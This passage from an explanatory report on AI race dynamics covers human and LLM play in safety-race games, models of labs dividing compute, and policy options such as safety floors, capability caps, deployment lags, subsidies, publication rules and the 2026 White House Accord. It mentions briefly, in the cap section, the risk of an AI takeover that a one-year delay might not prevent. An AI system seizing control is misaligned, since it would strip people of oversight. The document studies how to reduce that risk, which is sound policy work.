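The players responded to risk in very different ways, which the averages don't show. An evolutionary version of the game, in which successful strategies spread, predicts 99 percent unsafe play at the lowest risk level, 98 percent at the middle level and 2 percent at the highest. People behaved almost the same at the middle and highest levels. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development at the lowest level and almost never at the highest, as the theory predicts.

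People's play was also more varied than the models'. A computer search found eleven common patterns of play. All eleven occurred among the human participants, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose choices, like people's, depended mostly on the rival's last move.

A model's choices in this game are poor evidence of a stable attitude to safety. When the researchers told models to act as executives with different appetites for risk, unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher under the boldest description than under the most cautious. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The researchers did not report the same test for the larger models. In trials with three, four and five players, unsafe play did not rise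 or fall steadily with the number of rivals, but the payoffs also changed with group size.

Role-playing exercises allow a wider range of moves than experiments with only two choices. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe games in which people act as companies and governments. Races arose between companies, between state-backed companies, and between states. Governments tended to focus on competing with China, and labs on developing AI quickly. Good outcomes were most likely when players recognised the scale of the problem early, built trust over years and then agreed treaties with strong verification. These exercises have no control groups, so they can't show how much each step contributed.

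## Rules that would change the division

Labs that can't rely on each other's restraint may still accept a rule that changes what each of them chooses. In Gan's race, a lab accepts one more month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p.

V is the danger the month would remove, N is the number of labs, r is the rate at which labs discount later rewards, k is the decisiveness of the contest, and p is the prize's share of everything at stake. A regulator can try to change one of these terms, or it can fix part of how a lab divides its resources and let the lab choose the rest.

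### A minimum share for safety

The simplest rule is a floor on safety spending, such as the third of AI research budgets that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for in 2024. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the forum user ptd (2026) proposes that labs commit 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time their models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and a model that surpasses the top human experts might score about 210.

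The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. ptd also compares the $700 billion cost of the Chernobyl disaster with the few billion dollars that hackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2026. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index, which would make a model at 205 about 150 times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra. ptd admits that this assumption is heavily simplified, and that 25 percent so late may look like "a bad joke" beside stricter plans, but defends the number mainly because labs might agree to it, which would set a precedent.

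Both floors are far above the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic estimated went to safety in one week in July, according to EconoTimes. The 25 percent floor is a share of all compute, while the one-third floor is a share of research compute. A lab that uses half of its compute for capability research, a quarter for safety and a quarter for customers meets both. If it then moves the customers' quarter to capability research, it still meets the 25 percent floor. To meet the one-third floor, it would also have to put more compute into safety, because that floor requires at least one chip for safety for every two for capability.

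Gan models a safety floor that requires three racing labs to spend a larger share of their total compute on safety. With a 10 percent floor, the labs raise capability research from 50 to 59 percent of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 67.5 percent. With a 25 percent floor, they put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the chance falls to 54 percent. Gan's formulas imply that it would have fallen to 46 percent if they had kept capability research at 50 percent.

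The labs speed up because the floor lowers V. When safety knowledge builds up faster, another month of delay removes less danger, while a month's lead over a rival is worth as much as before. Real labs would probably speed up less than the model predicts, because Gan's payoffs leave out revenue. This omission lets the model's labs put 25 percent of their chips into safety and 75 percent into capability, with none left for customers.

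### A cap on capability research

A cap limits speed directly. In Dean and Larsen's example of their plan, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute. About two thirds of the freed compute goes to serving customers. The rest is split equally between misuse classifiers and research with little capability benefit, and that research's share rises from 4 to 11 percent.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI that improves AI) by a year. Gan's formula for arrival dates, applied to the takeoff period, gives a delay of almost nine months for a cut from 64 to 15 percent. Dean and Larsen think a year would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up a more lasting regime. They say they are not very confident in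 any single detail of the plan.

A cap and a safety floor work better together than either does alone. The table applies Gan's formulas to three labs, using the usual 5 percent safety share where there is no floor.

| Rule for all three labs | Share of all compute in capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| 25% floor for safety | 75% | 54% |
| 15% cap on capability research | 15% | 58% |
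| Both | 15% | 25% |

The floor alone removes 21 percentage points of risk and the cap alone removes 17, but together they remove 50. The cap prevents the labs from responding to better safety by speeding up, and the slower pace gives the extra safety research more time to take effect. Customers still get 60 percent of the compute, more than they had at the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a similar combination. Gan summarises it as minimum shares for customers and transparent safety research, limits on the model used for research, and a monthly ceiling on risk.

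To enforce a cap, outsiders need to know how a lab uses its chips. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job on its chips and convert different kinds of chip to a common unit. People and AI systems would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability work. An outside auditor would check the result. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these figures where false statements carry a penalty, such as in financial disclosures.

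Lifland argues that almost any rule for slowing AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs disclosures like these. Even a rule that isn't about compute, such as a delay before a lab may use a new model internally, is hard to enforce if auditors can see only some of the lab's chips.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, but claim that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies had strong reasons to mislead the auditors. If that means 6 percent of a lab's total compute, a lab that reported using 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent. An auditor could still confirm that the share had fallen from 64 percent. But that error exceeds the 3 to 4 percent of total compute that Anthropic seems to use for safety, so the audit would be of little use for enforcing a small minimum share for safety.

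The scheme also requires a definition of capability work. Westover and Sheffield want one that experts would apply fairly consistently and that would let a cap slow AI progress even after companies had adjusted to it. Their definition exempts some narrow kinds of safety work and product development. They suggest dropping one or both exemptions if these prove too hard to judge. Without the safety exemption, however, safety and capability research would compete for the same capped compute, and a racing lab would decide which to cut.

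Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that nobody has settled what "pacing" AI means in practice, so opponents attack policies that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. Leicht expects governments to try some form of pacing soon, and fears they will choose a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

One alternative restricts which models may help with research, rather than how labs use compute. Under a six-month lag, for example, a lab could use only models at least six months old for AI research. In Gan's model, a chip used for capability research achieves ten times as much at the end of the takeoff period as at the beginning, because stronger models help with the work. A lag would reduce that boost. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal use of new models to reallocating compute.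 The forum users elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate compute caps as about equal to lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more lasting effects.

### What one lab can achieve alone

A lab could also adopt a cap without waiting for its rivals. Suppose one of Gan's three labs cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of its compute, the share that would be best for all three together. Its rivals cut their shares only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three labs cut to 0.06 percent, the chance would fall to 6 percent, so one lab acting alone achieves 27 percent of the reduction from a common rule. A lab that cuts only to 10 percent, also alone, achieves 30 percent of the gain from a common 10 percent cap.

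The rivals slow down because the restrained lab is almost out of the contest. Each rival now has nearly an even chance of winning the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. By Gan's formulas, a month's delay reduces a rival's expected payoff by about 2.5 percent instead of 2.75, which is a small change. If the rivals had not slowed at all, the chance of catastrophe would have been 61 percent, so most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab creating less danger.

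Restraint also hurts the lab that tries it. Its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though a catastrophe becomes less likely. Each rival's expected payoff roughly doubles.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a more hopeful result. In their model, as UChicago Harris describes it, if a firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors also slow down, and every firm can end up better off.

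In the earlier invented race with a fixed pool of resources, two firms each put 21 percent of their budget into speed and expect a payoff of 14.6. If one firm binds itself to 17 percent, the other cuts to 20 percent. The chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe then falls from 21 to 19 percent, and the expected payoff rises to 15.2 for the committed firm and 19.4 for its rival.

The rival responds because only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe in this race. A firm with a more careful competitor has less to fear from losing, and so less reason to hurry. In Gan's model, every lab's systems add to the danger whoever wins, so a rival's caution doesn't make losing safer. The first firm gains only from moderate restraint, however. If it binds itself to 10 percent, its payoff falls to 12.4.

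Each firm would rather its rival made the commitment, and neither gains from a promise the other doesn't believe. Dean and Larsen argue that verified disclosures would let competitors trust a company that says it is slowing down. A lab could therefore have a reason to open its records before any law requires it.

### Dearer chips and cheaper safety

In the model by Jensen and colleagues, labs buy as much compute as they want, so a government can influence them through its price. Let α be the percentage gain in safety from 1 percent more safety compute, and β the percentage gain in performance from 1 percent more performance compute. Let θ be the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 percent. If the labs are identical, a higher price makes them safer if and only if

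θ > α/β.

A higher price for compute makes labs cut back on both safety and performance. If both grow with the square root of compute, the threshold for θ is 1. When θ is above 1, labs gain more safety from having weaker models than they lose from doing less safety work. When θ is below 1, a tax on compute makes a disaster more likely. Jensen and colleagues point out that there is much less research on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does. A government would therefore have to guess whether a tax would help.

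Subsidising only safety work avoids this problem, but the form of the subsidy matters. In the earlier race, three labs each put a sixth of the chips they have left after serving customers into safety. Suppose a government gives each lab extra chips, equal to a sixth of that stock, that can be used only for safety. The labs then move most of their own safety chips to capability, and total safety work rises only from 16.7 to 19.4 percent of the original stock. If the government instead adds one chip for every chip a lab puts into safety, the labs keep their own share at a sixth, and total safety work doubles to 33.3 percent. The government supplies the same number of chips in both cases.

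Giving a lab free chips for safety makes further safety work less valuable to it without reducing what the lab gives up to do that work. If the government instead matches each chip the lab moves to safety, the move achieves twice as much, so the lab has no reason to cut back. But the lab would then receive a subsidy for every chip it can label as safety, so the government would need the same definitions and audits as for a cap.

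Jensen and colleagues also consider giving one lab cheaper compute than its rivals. With a large enough subsidy, that lab can afford both to win the race and to be very careful, which can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as the government likes. Such a subsidy would concentrate power just as a merger would.

Smaller subsidies can make a disaster more likely. If safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance rises, helping the less productive lab catch up makes the race closer, and both labs put less effort into safety. The government should then support the more productive lab. Cheap compute for a lab that takes safety more seriously helps if the difference between the labs is large, but often increases the risk of disaster if it is small. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by computing equilibria for particular cases, so the patterns may not hold in other cases.

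### Immediate publication

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, both rivalry and free riding would disappear, as they did in the simple three-lab race. The condition at the start of this section would simplify to V ≥ r, the same as under a common rule. In Gan's main case, the labs would then put an average of 0.06 percent of their compute into capability research, though one lab might do most of that research while the others do almost none.

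Delays in publishing would bring back part of the contest. A lab that publishes three months late can keep a lead of up to three months. Under Gan's rule for dividing the prize, that lead raises the lab's chance of winning from 33 to almost 39 percent. Research that a lab never publishes has a similar effect.

Published findings would reach foreign rivals too. Gan notes that limiting publication to domestic labs would require a way to keep foreign labs out, which is hard to combine with openness. Criminals could also use the findings, but the model omits this danger because it covers only disastrous failures and loss of control.

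The model also assumes that each lab's compute keeps doubling whatever the rules are. If labs could no longer profit from their own discoveries, they might buy fewer chips. That would slow AI development further but also leave less compute for safety research and customers.

### The White House Accord

Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but they did not agree to publish their findings or limit their speed. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

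Each company promises four layers of controls and audits, which Gan lists as follows:

- controls inside the company to track what its models can do and how well aligned they are, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team to check these controls
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the results

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast a company may develop AI, but it does not rule out turning the four layers into law. Basu reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

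In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race. Each lab still chooses its own research share, and a lead brings the same reward as before, so the labs still put half of their compute into capability research. A promise to go slower would not be stable either, because each lab would gain by breaking it. If the four layers became law, companies would have to carry out the audits but could still choose their own speed.

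The audits could lower the danger if they led to more or better safety work. The 25 percent floor, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, gives an idea of what more safety work might achieve. For better safety work, Gan considers labs that learn 25 percent more from each month of safety research. The chance of catastrophe would be 63 percent if these labs kept the same speed, but they raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their compute, which brings the chance to 66 percent.

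Gan's model doesn't cover how well the audits would work. An evaluator might catch a dangerous model before the company uses it, and a board committee might protect safety staff from managers whose bonuses depend on launches. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so audits are unlikely to give a lab much assurance that its rivals are being careful. A lab would need that assurance before slowing down in the hope that its rivals would too.

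### Agreements between competitors

An agreement among labs to slow down could conflict with competition law, because competitors would be jointly delaying better products. Gan cites guidance from the US Department of Justice, which judges certain research ventures and the joint development of standards under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. A safety standard might pass this test, but it is less clear that an agreement to do less research would. Gan also cites advice to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

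Gan argues for treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. Under a common rule, customers would get more compute but wait longer for better models. The model doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't show whether customers would be better off overall. Gan doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless. If a government imposed the rule, the labs wouldn't have to agree on it among themselves.

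Labs might support such a rule for selfish reasons. In Gan's main case, the common rule more than triples each lab's expected payoff, mostly because the lab is more likely to survive to collect it. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may favour regulation because shared limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, raises the possibility that the big American labs want to protect their commercial lead, since they are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, erode it.

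A rule limiting capability research to 15 percent of a company's compute would be hardest on a new lab with few customers, because the lab would have little other use for its chips. An established lab could use the freed compute to serve paying customers. Regulators could avoid giving established labs this advantage by applying the cap only to companies with the most advanced models, but they would then have to decide when a fast-growing newcomer counted as one.
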